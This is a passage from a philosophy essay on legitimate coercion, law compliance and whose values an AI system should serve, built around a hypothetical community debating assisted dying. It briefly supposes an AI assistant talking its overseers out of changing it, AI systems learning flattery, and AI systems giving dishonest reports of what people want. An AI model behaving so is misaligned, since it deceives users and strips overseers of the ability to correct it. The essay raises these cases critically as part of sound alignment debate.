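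Anti-gay bias was already falling or stable before states legalised same-sex marriage. According to McGill University's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S* (2019), it fell about twice as fast afterwards. But in the 15 states that had not legalised same-sex marriage, bias rose right after the Supreme Court's ruling. This fits the idea that a law changes people's attitudes by showing them what their neighbours think, but may provoke people if it seems to come from outsiders.

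The contrast is not clear-cut. Judges, rather than voters or legislators, legalised same-sex marriage in many of the 35 states that had it before the ruling. The other 15 states were also already more conservative, so they might have reacted differently to any law. Eric Hehman, who led the research, thinks the laws changed attitudes but accepts that changing attitudes may also have produced the laws.

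Other researchers looked for a backlash and did not find one:

- Benjamin Bishin and his colleagues surveyed more than 2,400 people in June 2013, according to UCI, the University of California, Irvine. In LSE's *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (2016), they report no sign that advances in gay rights turned public opinion against them, even among evangelicals.
- Kazyak and Stange (2018), in *Backlash or a Positive Response*, surveyed people in Nebraska, where same-sex couples could not marry until the 2015 ruling. Support for same-sex marriage was significantly higher after the ruling than before it.
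- Cevat Aksoy and his colleagues studied European countries that gave same-sex couples legal recognition at different times. Writing for LSE, they estimate that these laws made people 3.6 percentage points more likely to agree that gay people should be free to live as they wish.

The Nebraska result is the hardest to reconcile with a backlash in states where the Supreme Court imposed the change. But the studies measured different things, and a Nebraskan could come to support same-sex marriage without feeling any warmer towards gay people. Volunteers on a website may also differ from the general public.

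More recent evidence suggests that a law doesn't fix attitudes permanently. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) used later data from the same website and found that the long decline in anti-gay bias had reversed between 2021 and 2024. The overall rise was tiny, from 0.11 to 0.12 on the test of quick associations. But conservatives' reported preference for straight people rose from 0.82 to 1.11 on a scale from −3 to 3, while liberals' fell slightly. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) shows a similar split in representative polls. Support for same-sex marriage fell from 71% in 2023 to 65% in May 2026, and among Republicans it fell from 55% in 2022 to 37%.

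The law stayed the same throughout this reversal. Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court last year turned away a challenge to its ruling, but that campaigners don't think the fight is over. If the 99 pass T, some of Ruth's allies will probably get used to it, but they could turn against it again if their leaders did.

### What separates a police officer from a robber

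A robber and a police officer can both make Edwin move by threatening him. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart noted that a man threatened by a gunman is *obliged* to hand over his money but has no *obligation* to do so. A legal system differs from a gunman because its officials accept common rules, including rules about who may make and change the law. A police officer usually acts under published rules that bind her too, and Edwin can complain to a court if she breaks them.

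An anti-realist can accept all of this, because it describes how people behave. But the police who enforced apartheid in South Africa also acted under published rules, so rules alone don't make coercion legitimate. Someone can still ask, as Leff did, who gave the people who made the rules their authority. Three philosophers tried to answer without relying on a moral law that everyone already accepts.

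**Hobbes** thought people call "good" whatever they happen to want. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued from their wish to stay alive:

1. Without a common power, nobody is safe, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by surprise or with help from others.
2. So everyone has a reason to give up private violence if the others do too.
3. Promises to do so are worthless unless someone punishes those who break them.
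4. So everyone has a reason to obey a ruler who can protect them.

On this view, a police officer differs from a robber because the officer protects you from robbery, while the robber takes your money and leaves you unprotected from the next one. But a gang that kept good order would then also count as a government, and Hobbes accepted this. He thought a conqueror who spares people in return for obedience has the same authority as a ruler they chose. He also thought that someone who promises a thief money to save his own life must pay, unless the law releases him from the promise.

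Nearly everyone wants to stay alive, but some people want other things more. Edwin might prefer prison or death to standing aside while a doctor does what Edwin considers murder. Like Holmes's conditions of social life, the wish for security also doesn't settle the choice between K, T and W.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asked for more than security and argued that citizens use political power properly only under a constitution whose essentials they can all reasonably be expected to endorse. Reasonable citizens, in his sense, are willing to offer others fair terms and keep to them if the others do, and they accept that careful thinkers can disagree about religion and morality. A robber fails this test because he cannot reasonably expect his victim to endorse a rule that lets him take the money.

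The test's implications for assisted dying are less clear. In 1997 Rawls, Nagel, Scanlon and three other philosophers urged the US Supreme Court to recognise a constitutional right, in some circumstances, to a doctor's help in dying. The court unanimously declined. Ruth could meet every condition for being reasonable and still think the philosophers had misjudged the danger to vulnerable patients.

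Rawls's principle also depends on valuing fair terms with people who disagree. Someone who thinks his church should make the law, whatever other people believe, rejects this value. Rawls thought society should contain such views if they threatened its institutions, and did not think it owed this person a justification he would accept. Rawls may be right, but society would still be using force against this person on the basis of a principle he rejects.

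In *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), Bernard Williams agreed with Hobbes that a state must first provide order and safety. But he argued that it must also offer each person it coerces a justification of its power. If people accept the justification only because that same power has made them accept it, their acceptance doesn't count. Williams thought this demand came from politics itself, not from a morality prior to it. The Spartans, for example, treated the helots as enemies rather than subjects, ruling them by terror and, it is said, declaring war on them every year.

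This gives the 99 a useful test. They can tell Ruth that her vote counted equally, that she can campaign to repeal T, and that no doctor has to take part. If she accepted the vote only because the police had silenced everyone who criticised it, her acceptance would prove nothing. The people who became more favourable to same-sex marriage after it became law are a different case, because its opponents remained free to argue against it.

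The philosopher Charles Larmore objects that Williams relies on a moral principle after all, because he needs one to explain why rulers owe their subjects a justification. Williams could say that rulers who offer none are dominating people rather than ruling them. But a Spartan could agree and carry on, because the difference gives him a reason to change only if he cares about it.

Hobbes relies on a wish to survive, Rawls on fairness, and Williams on a concern not to rule by domination alone. The wish to survive is the most widely shared of these values but gives the least guidance about which laws to have. An anti-realist who shares all three values can distinguish an officer's use of force from a robber's, and so can a realist, but neither can guarantee that the person being arrested will agree.

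### Why people obey the law

The American psychologist Tom Tyler studied why people obey the law, which is a different question from whether they have a reason to. He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in 1984, and 804 of them again a year later, and published the results in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He asked how often they broke six laws, including those against speeding, littering, drunk driving and shoplifting. He also asked how likely they thought they were to be caught, whether their friends would disapprove, whether they thought each offence was wrong, and whether they felt they should obey the law even when they disagreed with it.

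People's own moral views were the best predictor of whether they said they obeyed the law. Their belief that the law deserved obedience also made a difference, even after Tyler controlled for the other factors, but fear of being caught made little difference. Residents who had dealt with the police or courts tended to think better of them if they felt they had received a fair hearing, even when the outcome went against them.

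If Tyler is right, the 99 can affect how Ruth's side responds to T by the way they treat it. A hearing in which someone listens to Edwin and explains the fine may do more for future compliance than a larger fine. But critics have found several weaknesses in this research:

- People reported their own offences, most of them minor. Someone who respects the police may be less willing to admit to speeding.
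- A correlation doesn't show which way the influence runs. People who break the law may come to think less of it afterwards. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in a 2017 review that researchers had not yet established that fair treatment causes people to obey.
- The criminologist Justice Tankebe points out that people may say they ought to obey because they feel powerless to do anything else. Their answers would then look like acceptance when they were closer to resignation.

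An experiment by David Weisburd and his colleagues (2022) addressed some of these problems. They chose 120 high-crime areas across three American cities and randomly assigned half to officers who had taken an intensive course in treating people fairly. Recorded crime fell by 14% relative to the other areas. Residents were less likely to think the police harassed people, but no more likely to regard the police as legitimate. Fair treatment may therefore reduce crime for some reason other than the one Tyler proposed.

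Fear also matters more than the Chicago interviews suggest. When the Montreal police went on strike for a day in October 1969, people robbed banks and looted shops within hours, though most residents did neither. A law can rely on most people to comply willingly, but it usually needs some force to deal with the rest.

### The end of slavery in the United States

Slavery depended on force long before the Civil War. Owners whipped people who resisted, patrols hunted those who ran away, and a federal law of 1850 made officials in free states help return them. So the alternative to war in 1861 was an arrangement that already relied on force and that not everyone had accepted. Holmes fought in the war as a young man and later concluded that men with incompatible deep wishes will try to kill each other. The war, which ended slavery, killed around 700,000 people.

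The House of Representatives passed the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, by 119 to 56 in January 1865, while the rebel states had no members there. The states ratified it that December, after President Andrew Johnson had pressed the defeated states to agree as part of their return to the Union. Mississippi refused and did not ratify it until 1995.

The American Civil War permanently ended the legal ownership of people in the United States, and about four million people became free. But most white Southerners did not accept Black people as equals. Southern legislatures soon passed "Black Codes", which let officials arrest Black people for having no job and hire them out to employers. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, allowed forced labour as a punishment for crime, and states used this exception for decades.

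Congress responded with military rule and two more amendments, which promised equal protection of the laws and banned racial restrictions on voting. Black men voted in large numbers, and the Ku Klux Klan murdered and beat people to stop them. In 1871 President Ulysses Grant sent troops to South Carolina and suspended, in nine counties, the right to challenge imprisonment. Federal officers arrested hundreds of men, and Klan violence there collapsed.

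Northern voters lost interest in paying for the troops that protected Republican governments in the South, and in 1877 the federal government withdrew the last of them. Over the next three decades, Southern states took the vote away from most Black citizens. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904. Many Black Southerners kept quiet in those years because they feared lynching, not because they accepted the result.

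After the Voting Rights Act of 1965, federal officials registered voters themselves where local officials would not. The share of eligible Black Mississippians who were registered rose from about 7% to about 60% within three years. Federal force worked in 1871 and again after 1965, so it failed in between in large part because the government wasn't using it. Force could protect people's rights without their neighbours' agreement, but only while the government was willing to use it.

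### Prohibition

The United States banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks with far more support than most laws have. The House approved the Eighteenth Amendment by 282 to 128 in 1917, and an even larger share of the Senate voted for it. Of the 48 states, 46 ratified it. Prohibition took effect in January 1920, and the country repealed it in December 1933.

Prohibition did reduce drinking in the United States. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that alcohol consumption fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose within a few years to 60 or 70%. But enforcement was difficult because bootleggers and their customers both wanted the sale, so neither would call the police. Criminal gangs grew rich from the trade. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923 and left most of the work to a small federal force. In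 1929 Congress raised the maximum penalty for a first offence to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, which made the law more hated but not much more effective.

The Depression helped bring about the repeal of Prohibition by making taxes on drink and jobs in breweries attractive. When states elected conventions to decide the matter in 1933, nearly three-quarters of the votes went to candidates who favoured repeal. Majorities of legislators had adopted Prohibition without a national referendum. Many supporters of the amendment had expected it to spare beer and wine, until Congress defined an intoxicating drink as anything over 0.5% alcohol. Prohibition lasted in places where most people wanted it, such as Mississippi, which kept its own ban until 1966.

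A ban on assisted dying is hard to enforce for the same reason Prohibition was. The patient and the person who helps her want the same thing, so neither is likely to report it. Slavery was different because it had victims who ran away, testified and fought. Ruth can answer that some patients ask to die because their families pressure them, and that these patients won't call the police either. So the fact that a law is hard to enforce is a reason to expect it to work badly, but doesn't prove that it is wrong.

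### Signs of compliance without acceptance

Some signs suggest that people are obeying a law only because they have to:

- **Compliance drops when enforcement does.** White Southerners' respect for Black voting rights disappeared once the troops had gone. If people in the community block the surgery whenever the constable is away, the 99 have the same problem.
- **Penalties keep rising.** A government that needs five-year sentences to stop people selling whisky has probably not persuaded them that they shouldn't.
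- **People obey the letter of the law and defeat its purpose.** Southern states replaced slavery with forced labour for convicts. During Prohibition, doctors wrote prescriptions for whisky.
- **Officials and juries won't enforce it.** They live among the people the law affects, and often share their views.
- **People say one thing in public and another in private.** An anonymous poll can reveal this, as it can reveal false agreement after a public meeting.
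- **Nobody criticises the law, and criticism is dangerous.** Open opposition can be a better sign, because people who campaign for repeal while obeying the law accept at least the procedure.

No single sign is conclusive. People cheat on taxes they think are fair, and some break speed limits they would vote to keep. The 99 could learn more by temporarily relaxing enforcement of T, without putting any patient at risk, and watching what people do. This check works only while people can disobey, so the 99 would learn nothing from it about a rule that an AI system's built-in limits made impossible to break.

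## Whose values should a powerful AI system serve?

Suppose the 99 buy an AI system to run their medical services. It answers patients' questions, recommends treatments and controls the surgery's drug cabinet. Omar's friend Nadia, whose painful illness falls outside T because it won't kill her, asks the system to help her die.

Until now, different people have done the persuading, the counting and the enforcing. Omar argued with Ruth, someone counted the ballots, and someone else moved Edwin from the surgery door. One AI system could do all of this. It could talk Nadia into or out of her request, and in experiments such systems have already out-persuaded expert humans. It could tell the community what patients want after influencing those wants. It could also keep the cabinet locked without exception, whereas a constable can look the other way and a jury can acquit.

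The number of people who rely on an AI system also matters. If millions rely on the same one, its values and mistakes affect all of them, whereas a doctor with unusual views affects only her own patients, who can ask another doctor.

In AI research, *alignment* means making a system act on chosen values or instructions. Lu (2026) observes in *Meta-ethics and AI* that engineers currently decide which values their products follow. They may train a system to produce the kind of answers that people rate highly, or train it on a written list of principles. Steingrüber and Baum point out that these techniques put values into a system without settling whose values they should be. The raters could be philosophers or passers-by, and the list could come from a company or a referendum.

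There are at least seven candidates, and they would not all treat Nadia alike:

| Whose values | What this assumes about moral facts | What the assistant does for Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | Nothing | Helps her, unless a rule against harming others stops it |
| The developer's | Nothing | Follows company policy, which may be to give her a helpline number |
| An elected government's | Nothing | Tells her that T doesn't cover her |
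| Moral experts' | Usually that there are moral truths and some people know them better | Follows the experts' verdict on cases like hers |
| The majority's, among those affected | Nothing if the argument is equality, but a correct answer if the argument is that crowds are wise | Follows T, if only the 99 count as affected |
| Those people would have if better informed | Nothing beyond people's own improved wishes | Helps her only if those wishes agree that it should |
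| Principles that people with different values could each accept | Nothing that they would have to agree on | Protects her from pressure, and follows a fair procedure on the rest |

### The user

The best argument for serving the user, say Nadia, is that it is her life. An assistant that does what she wants doesn't impose anyone else's values on her. But what she wants is not always clear, for example when she types "How much of my painkiller would kill me?" *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Iason Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could follow.

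- **Instructions.** The assistant gives her the number. King Midas got what he literally asked for too, and everything he touched turned to gold.
- **Expressed intentions.** It works out whether she wants to die or to avoid an accidental overdose.
- **Revealed preferences.** It infers what she wants from what she does. But many different sets of preferences would fit the same behaviour, and people rarely face choices like this one, so there is little behaviour to learn from.
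- **Informed preferences.** It does what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts, including that a quarter of the patients in Ruth's report felt much better within a year.
- **Interests.** It does what is best for her, whatever she wants.
- **Values.** It does what it morally ought to do, according to some person or society.

Gabriel objects to following preferences mainly because they can be bad guides. People want things that harm them, and some want to harm or control others. People also adapt their preferences to hardship. If Nadia has heard for years that she is a burden, her request may show only how little she has learned to expect. On Hume's view, better information would not always help, because a fully informed person who reasoned well could still have any aim at all. Interests look safer because people broadly agree that health, shelter and friendship are good for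 them, but they disagree about whether death can be in someone's interest.

Those who favor serving the user's values can add John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm others. The assistant would then help Nadia, but not a nephew who wanted to hasten her death. Ruth would object that helping Nadia does harm others, because it makes other sick people feel they should ask to die too. So someone other than the user has to decide what counts as harm.

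### The developer and the government

The developer is an obvious choice because it knows the system's weaknesses, may be liable if a patient dies, and has to choose some values before it can sell anything. But nobody elected it. A company might forbid its assistant to discuss death because it fears bad publicity, and a patient in agony would then be unable to discuss it with the assistant. The company can answer that customers who dislike its rules may buy from someone else, but that is a good answer only if those customers are able to switch.

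An elected government has a better claim to speak for the people it governs, and they can remove it. If the assistant follows the government, it tells Nadia what T says, and the community can change its answer by changing the law. Gabriel finds this appealing but gives three reasons why it cannot be enough:

1. Some societies support oppressive practices, and governing a territory doesn't give anyone the right to use AI for these.
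2. Even decent societies disagree with each other, and AI systems that each served one society's morality could make their conflicts worse.
3. Advanced AI may be a global technology, like the internet, that is hard to divide along national borders.

A defender of elected governments could accept limits on what those governments may order an AI system to do, such as a ban on using it to kill patients who want to live. But the limits would then have to come from somewhere other than the government, and a developer may claim the right to set them.

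### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

In early 2026, the American government and the AI company Anthropic fell out over the military's use of Anthropic's model, Claude. The Department of Defense wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of people in the United States, and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Officials said that they didn't intend either use, but that a private company should not decide what the military could lawfully do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible, and that current systems were too unreliable for such weapons.

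On 27 February, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Defense Department. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. She thought they were probably punishment for the company's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

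Those rulings concerned how the government had treated a supplier, not whose values Claude should serve. Each side had a point on the latter. The government answers to voters, but voters had never been asked about these two uses, and "lawful" covers many uses that legislators never considered. Anthropic could refuse to sell something it thought dangerous, as any supplier might. But if every leading developer refused too, a few executives would be setting limits on national defence.

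### Moral experts

If neither the company nor the government knows what is right, the community could ask people who have studied the question. Steingrüber and Baum call such approaches epistocratic, or based on rule by those who know. The argument for them is strongest if there are moral truths that some people know better than others.

The 99 would struggle to find such people, because moral philosophers disagree about which theory is correct. But experts might not need to agree. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend maximising expected choiceworthiness, a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. Applying it means multiplying how good or bad an act would be on each moral view by the probability that the view is correct, adding up the results, and choosing the act with the highest total.

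Suppose a panel thinks there is a 70% chance that helping Nadia die would be moderately good, which it scores as +2, and a 30% chance that it would be a grave wrong, which it scores as −10. Refusing scores 0. Helping scores 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6, so the assistant should refuse, even though the panel thinks helping is probably right. If the panel scored the wrong as −4 instead, helping would score +0.2, and the assistant should help.

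The answer depends on numbers that Ruth and Omar would dispute. Gabriel similarly objects that people who use such a method still have to convince others who assign different probabilities. He thinks the problem would remain even if someone discovered the true moral theory, because reasonable people would still disagree. Building the theory into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on them and could lead to domination. A realist may reply that any choice imposes something on someone, so it might as well be the truth. That is fair if the experts have the truth, but the people who must obey them have no way to check whether they do.

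### Steingrüber and Baum on coercion by AI

Perhaps, then, the people whom a system affects should choose its values. Steingrüber and Baum examine this idea closely. They begin with what they call a justificatory gap:

1. If we were certain which rules an AI system should follow, we could justify imposing them by showing that they were correct.
2. But reasonable people disagree about what is right. They also disagree about whether there is a correct answer, whether it is the same for everyone, and how anyone could know it.
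3. So we cannot justify the rules by showing that they are correct.
4. A democratic approach tries to fill the gap with a political justification, that everyone affected had a say.

Moral uncertainty explains only part of the gap, because an assistant also has to weigh law and manners. Nadia's suffering is a moral reason to help her, T is a legal reason not to, and manners affect how bluntly the assistant should talk about death. People disagree about how strong each reason is and which kind should take priority.

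The first step may give too much weight to certainty. If being right doesn't by itself entitle anyone to impose her view, the gap would remain even without moral uncertainty.

Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising case for democracy is that it prevents illegitimate coercion. They distinguish coercion from authority, which gives people reasons to do as they are told. A self-driving car that won't exceed the speed limit doesn't order its passenger to go slower. It just goes slower. The people who coerce the passenger, if anyone does, are those who chose the car's limits. To show that democratic control is better than expert control on these grounds, its supporters must establish four claims:

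1. **An AI system's limits can coerce its users.** Steingrüber and Baum think this is possible in principle, since someone can coerce you by controlling what you do with your bank account. Whether it happens depends on the alternatives. If your assistant refuses to order meat but you can easily use another or go to the butcher, it coerces you no more than a vegan supermarket does. If everyone has to shop through that assistant, it does coerce you.
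2. **The coercion would be unjustified.** Coercion seems wrong unless someone can justify it, and moral uncertainty removes the simplest justification. But a rule such as maximising expected choiceworthiness might supply another.
3. **A democratic procedure could justify it.** Apart from the bootstrapping problem of justifying the procedure itself, everyone affected might agree on too little. An assistant needs more guidance than "don't poison people who want to live", and any further rule would again coerce those who reject it.
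4. **Experts could not prevent it.** In fact they might, by making sure that people can always choose between systems with different values.

Steingrüber and Baum think each of the four claims needs more argument than it has had, but they don't claim that democratic approaches fail. They suggest combining expert judgement with public input, and preventing any one AI system, or several with the same values, from becoming unavoidable.

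By this test, Anthropic's two exceptions didn't coerce the Department of Defense, which could buy from OpenAI instead. Nadia's position is worse, because if the assistant controls the only drug cabinet for miles, whoever set its rules is coercing her. Competition protects people from a developer's values, but not from values imposed by law. The community could buy a second assistant with different values, but both would have to obey T, so her choice between them would make little difference.

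Competition also protects only users. If W were the law and everyone could pick an assistant, a man who wanted his sick mother to die could steer her towards one that never asked about family pressure, and she would appear to have chosen it freely. So a common law is still needed even if there is a market in assistants.

### The case against following the majority

A majority might also choose badly. Neuman (2026) notes in *Justice After Identity* that majority support doesn't make a discriminatory policy just. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, think this is reason enough to stop aligning AI to people's combined preferences.

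Kazeev and Phan argue that training an AI system on people's ratings of its answers produces flattery, because people say they want accuracy and honesty but tend to reward answers that agree with them. They also cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, with majorities in some countries. They count well over two billion adults in countries where surveys find that most people reject homosexuality. Where such views are in the majority, an AI system would have to either go along with them or override them.

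One proposal is a "floor" of standards that no majority could lower. Under this proposal, an AI system should try to solve the user's actual problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Above the floor, it should adapt to local language and customs, and to disagreements in which no external test shows that one side is right.

The floor would protect Nadia from being misled about her prognosis. An assistant that aimed only to keep patients alive might learn to tell them that their pain would probably pass, and one that aimed only to please them might agree that their cases were hopeless. Kazeev and Phan rule out both, because they treat honesty as a limit on what a system may do rather than as one good to weigh against others. The assistant could choose its words and timing with care, as a decent doctor would, but it could not invent a prognosis.

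One objection is that the floor expresses the values of one culture. Kazeev and Phan admit that any defence of it comes from some tradition, but they say that each part is judged by something other than opinion: accuracy by the facts, competence by results, honesty by what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether officials apply rules predictably. They also think that people with almost any goals need these things. They answer the complaint that the floor is undemocratic by arguing that a fair procedure can still produce bad rules.

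The floor is more useful against lies than against cruelty. Hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and an assistant could give a parent accurate, honest and lawful advice on how to do it. Kazeev and Phan can point to evidence that hitting harms children, but a parent who accepts the evidence may still value obedience more. To rule out the parent's request, they need a moral premise about children that the floor doesn't include. The floor also doesn't settle the choice between K, T and W, since supporters of each could be accurate, honest and law-abiding. Kazeev and Phan have shown that a majority's preferences shouldn't decide everything, but they haven't answered the question the 99 started with.

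### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a different way to avoid building people's present mistakes into a powerful machine. He called it *coherent extrapolated volition*. Roughly, an AI system would work like this:

1. Predict what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished to be.
2. Include the effect of people having "grown up farther together", so that they had influenced each other.
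3. Find where the resulting wishes agree.
4. Act on those wishes, and hold back where they conflict.

The proposal doesn't require moral facts independent of people's wishes. If such facts exist, and wiser people would come to care about them, following it might still lead an AI system to them. The best argument for the proposal is historical. An AI system that had served the majority of white Americans in 1850 might have preserved slavery forever, whereas one that served what they would have wanted with more knowledge and imagination might not have. Ruth and Omar each corrected a factual mistake in a single evening, and there is no reason to treat the opinions they held at the end of it as final.

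Their evening also illustrates the main objection, that wishes may not converge. By the end they agreed on the facts and still disagreed about W. More time might have brought them together, but people who start with different values could also move further apart as they work out what those values imply. Even one person's improved wishes may depend on how she reaches them. Ruth may end up with different views if she hears about a patient in agony before, rather than after, she hears about a patient whose family pressured her. There is also no standard way to make a person wiser. Someone has to decide whether to give the imaginary Ruth more logic, more sympathy or more experience of illness, and the choice could determine what she wants.

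Yudkowsky replies that the system should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. That would rule out a great deal, since hardly anyone would want a plague, however they had reached their views. His defenders add that several different results could all be good, and that the lack of a single best answer doesn't make every answer equally good. These replies are reasonable when the alternative is catastrophe, but they help Nadia much less. If extrapolated wishes conflict about her case, the assistant holds back and the cabinet stays locked, which is what supporters of K and T wanted.

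Kazeev and Phan object that the proposal still makes what people want the final test of what the AI system should do. If wiser people would approve of lying to patients for their own good, the system would lie to patients. A supporter could answer that wiser people might be right about this. But present-day people would have to rely on the system's report of what their wiser selves want, and a mistaken or dishonest system could give the same report.

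### Principles that people could each accept

Gabriel asks whether there is a fair way to choose principles for AI when people disagree. He thinks it is a mistake to start by looking for the true moral theory. He borrows Rawls's idea of an *overlapping consensus*, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. A Catholic may oppose torture because human life is sacred, and an atheist because it causes suffering, but both can support a rule against helping torturers.

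This approach assumes that people are free and equal, but it doesn't need moral facts that everyone recognises. The best argument for it is that people would live under principles they had reason to accept, so nobody would impose a whole morality on anyone else. Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles.

**Human rights** already have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. They would forbid the assistant to kill a patient who wants to live. But the most widely supported rights mostly prohibit actions, and those that set goals, such as a right to health care, are more controversial. Rights to life and to self-determination also conflict over assisted dying. Codes of ethics written for AI have similar limits. Gabriel reports on an analysis of 84 codes, which found that they converge on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differ on what these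 mean. Companies wrote the largest share of the codes, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little part in them.

Rawls imagined people choosing from behind a **veil of ignorance**, without knowing their own place in society. Ruth and Omar expect that W would spare six people a painful death and lead one to die because of family pressure. As Neuman explains, the economist John Harsanyi thought that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would maximise average welfare. She would choose W unless she thought the pressured death was more than six times as bad as one of the painful ones. Rawls's chooser would protect whoever was worst off, so she would first have to decide whether that was the pressured patient or one of the other six. The veil removes the influence of self-interest, which wasn't the basis of Ruth and Omar's arguments.

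**Social choice** uses a rule to combine people's actual views. It raises all the difficulties about voters, options and voting rules that the 99 faced.

Gabriel has since put more weight on the process than on any list. In a talk at the University of Oxford, he criticised two popular goals for AI systems, following people's intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", for neglecting the need to justify a system's actions to those they affect. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) proposes that AI systems should follow principles that come out of fair processes. In an earlier essay, Gabriel argued that systems which help to shape society's basic institutions must also support citizens' rights and pay special attention to the worst off. That standard would apply to a medical assistant that a whole community depends on, but probably not to a program that recommends films.

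The main objection is that people can reasonably disagree about which process is fair. *A Matter of Principle?* treats alignment as the fair treatment of people's claims, and *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Nadia's claim to decide about her own death looks stronger than a healthy neighbour's wish that nobody should die that way. It is less clear that it outweighs the claim of Ruth's disabled brother, who fears that W would put pressure on him. Equal votes don't reflect these differences, and a process that tried to measure them would need a view about what matters most.

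Gabriel can reply that the parties need to agree only about one subject, not about morality in general. The 99 might then be able to settle how the assistant behaves even if they never agree on the law. Ruth and Omar could both accept that it should tell patients the truth, ask in private whether anyone is pressuring them, offer pain relief first, and never be the first to mention assisted dying. Nadia would still not get the drug. But agreement on vague principles can hide the conflict. Neuman warns that an AI system may learn to acknowledge every perspective and recommend compromise without saying whose interests must give way. For example, the assistant would be refusing Nadia without admitting it if it told her that this is a complex issue on which thoughtful people differ.

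### Which mistake about moral facts costs more

Gabriel thinks that whether moral facts exist matters little to alignment. He argues that in practice people can only give an AI system their beliefs about what is valuable, and that shared beliefs help a community cooperate whether or not they are true. Others think that a system's designers should worry about being wrong on this question. An early paper on the problem, Worley's *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2019), compared the consequences of wrongly assuming that moral facts exist with those of wrongly assuming that they don't.

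He assumed that wrongly trusting a dangerous design is far worse than wrongly rejecting a safe one, since a very powerful AI system could destroy humanity. He then imagined a world with two people. Alice wants to be the only one who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only one who eats pie, so they could both be happy.

- **The designers wrongly assume moral facts.** The system takes the Golden Rule to be a moral fact. Alice doesn't want others to eat cake, so it concludes that she shouldn't eat cake either, and it treats Bob and his pie in the same way. Neither gets what they want, for the sake of a rule that has no authority.
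- **The designers wrongly deny moral facts.** The Golden Rule really is a moral fact, but the system only learns that Alice and Bob both value fairness. It follows fairness, which often leads to the same result as the Golden Rule, though not always.

Worley concluded that wrongly assuming moral facts exist is more dangerous than wrongly denying them, because a system that denies moral facts may still pick up some of them from people's values. He thought it safest to assume neither view and leave the system open to evidence for either.

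The advice is sensible, but the argument for it is weak. The harm in the first case comes from a crude reading of the Golden Rule. A system that believed in moral facts could also believe that it knew very few of them. More importantly, Worley measured both mistakes by how well the system satisfies human preferences, and said that the system need not follow moral truths that contradict those preferences. A realist would reject that measure. If nearly everyone's preferences were unjust, as they were in societies that took slavery for granted, a system that satisfied them perfectly would be making a terrible mistake, but it would have made no mistake by Worley's measure.

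In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the writer C. S. Lewis imagined a generation that could choose the values of everyone born after it. He thought that teachers who believe in a natural law are bound by it themselves and pass on what they have received. People who had stopped believing in it, he feared, would have only their own impulses to guide them, so they would rule later generations as tyrants.

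The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether, if there is no objective moral law, people who hope to give AI systems lasting values would be tyrants. He denies that this follows, and adds that even if it did, it would be no evidence that a moral law exists. Suppose you can create either Alice, who will want only paperclips, or Bob, who will love joy. Creating Bob doesn't enslave him, because he acts on his own values and nobody holds him in chains. Breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain would be quite different. But Carlsmith accepts that the distinction is less clear for young children, who don't yet have settled values to respect, and that adults also shape each other's values all the time. He leans towards moral anti-realism, but wants humanity to be able to notice and respond if realism turns out to be true.

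How much harm either mistake does therefore depends on whether people can correct it. If the 99 wrongly build a moral law into their assistant, or wrongly leave one out, they can change the assistant next year, as long as they have kept the power to do so and it hasn't talked them out of wanting to. This is a strong reason not to give any system or group of people permanent control over everyone's values. The ability to correct mistakes protects individual patients less, because a later change can't bring Nadia back if the assistant wrongly helps her die, or undo the pain she suffers in the meantime if it wrongly refuses.

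## Asking the public what values an AI system should have

To decide how their medical assistant should treat Nadia, the 99 could ask everyone. AI companies have tried something similar with samples of the public. The organisers choose whom to ask, collect statements or judgements, filter them, combine them, write the results as rules, train a system on them, and check how it behaves. As with voting, a choice at any of these steps can change the result.

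### Anthropic's trial with 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on a "constitution", which used to be a list of short principles. One AI model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and the model in training learns from these choices. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tested what would happen if members of the public supplied the principles. They made a choice that mattered at every step:

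1. **Whom to ask.** They recruited 1,002 US adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed this would do little harm, but they also cite a survey in which only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT.
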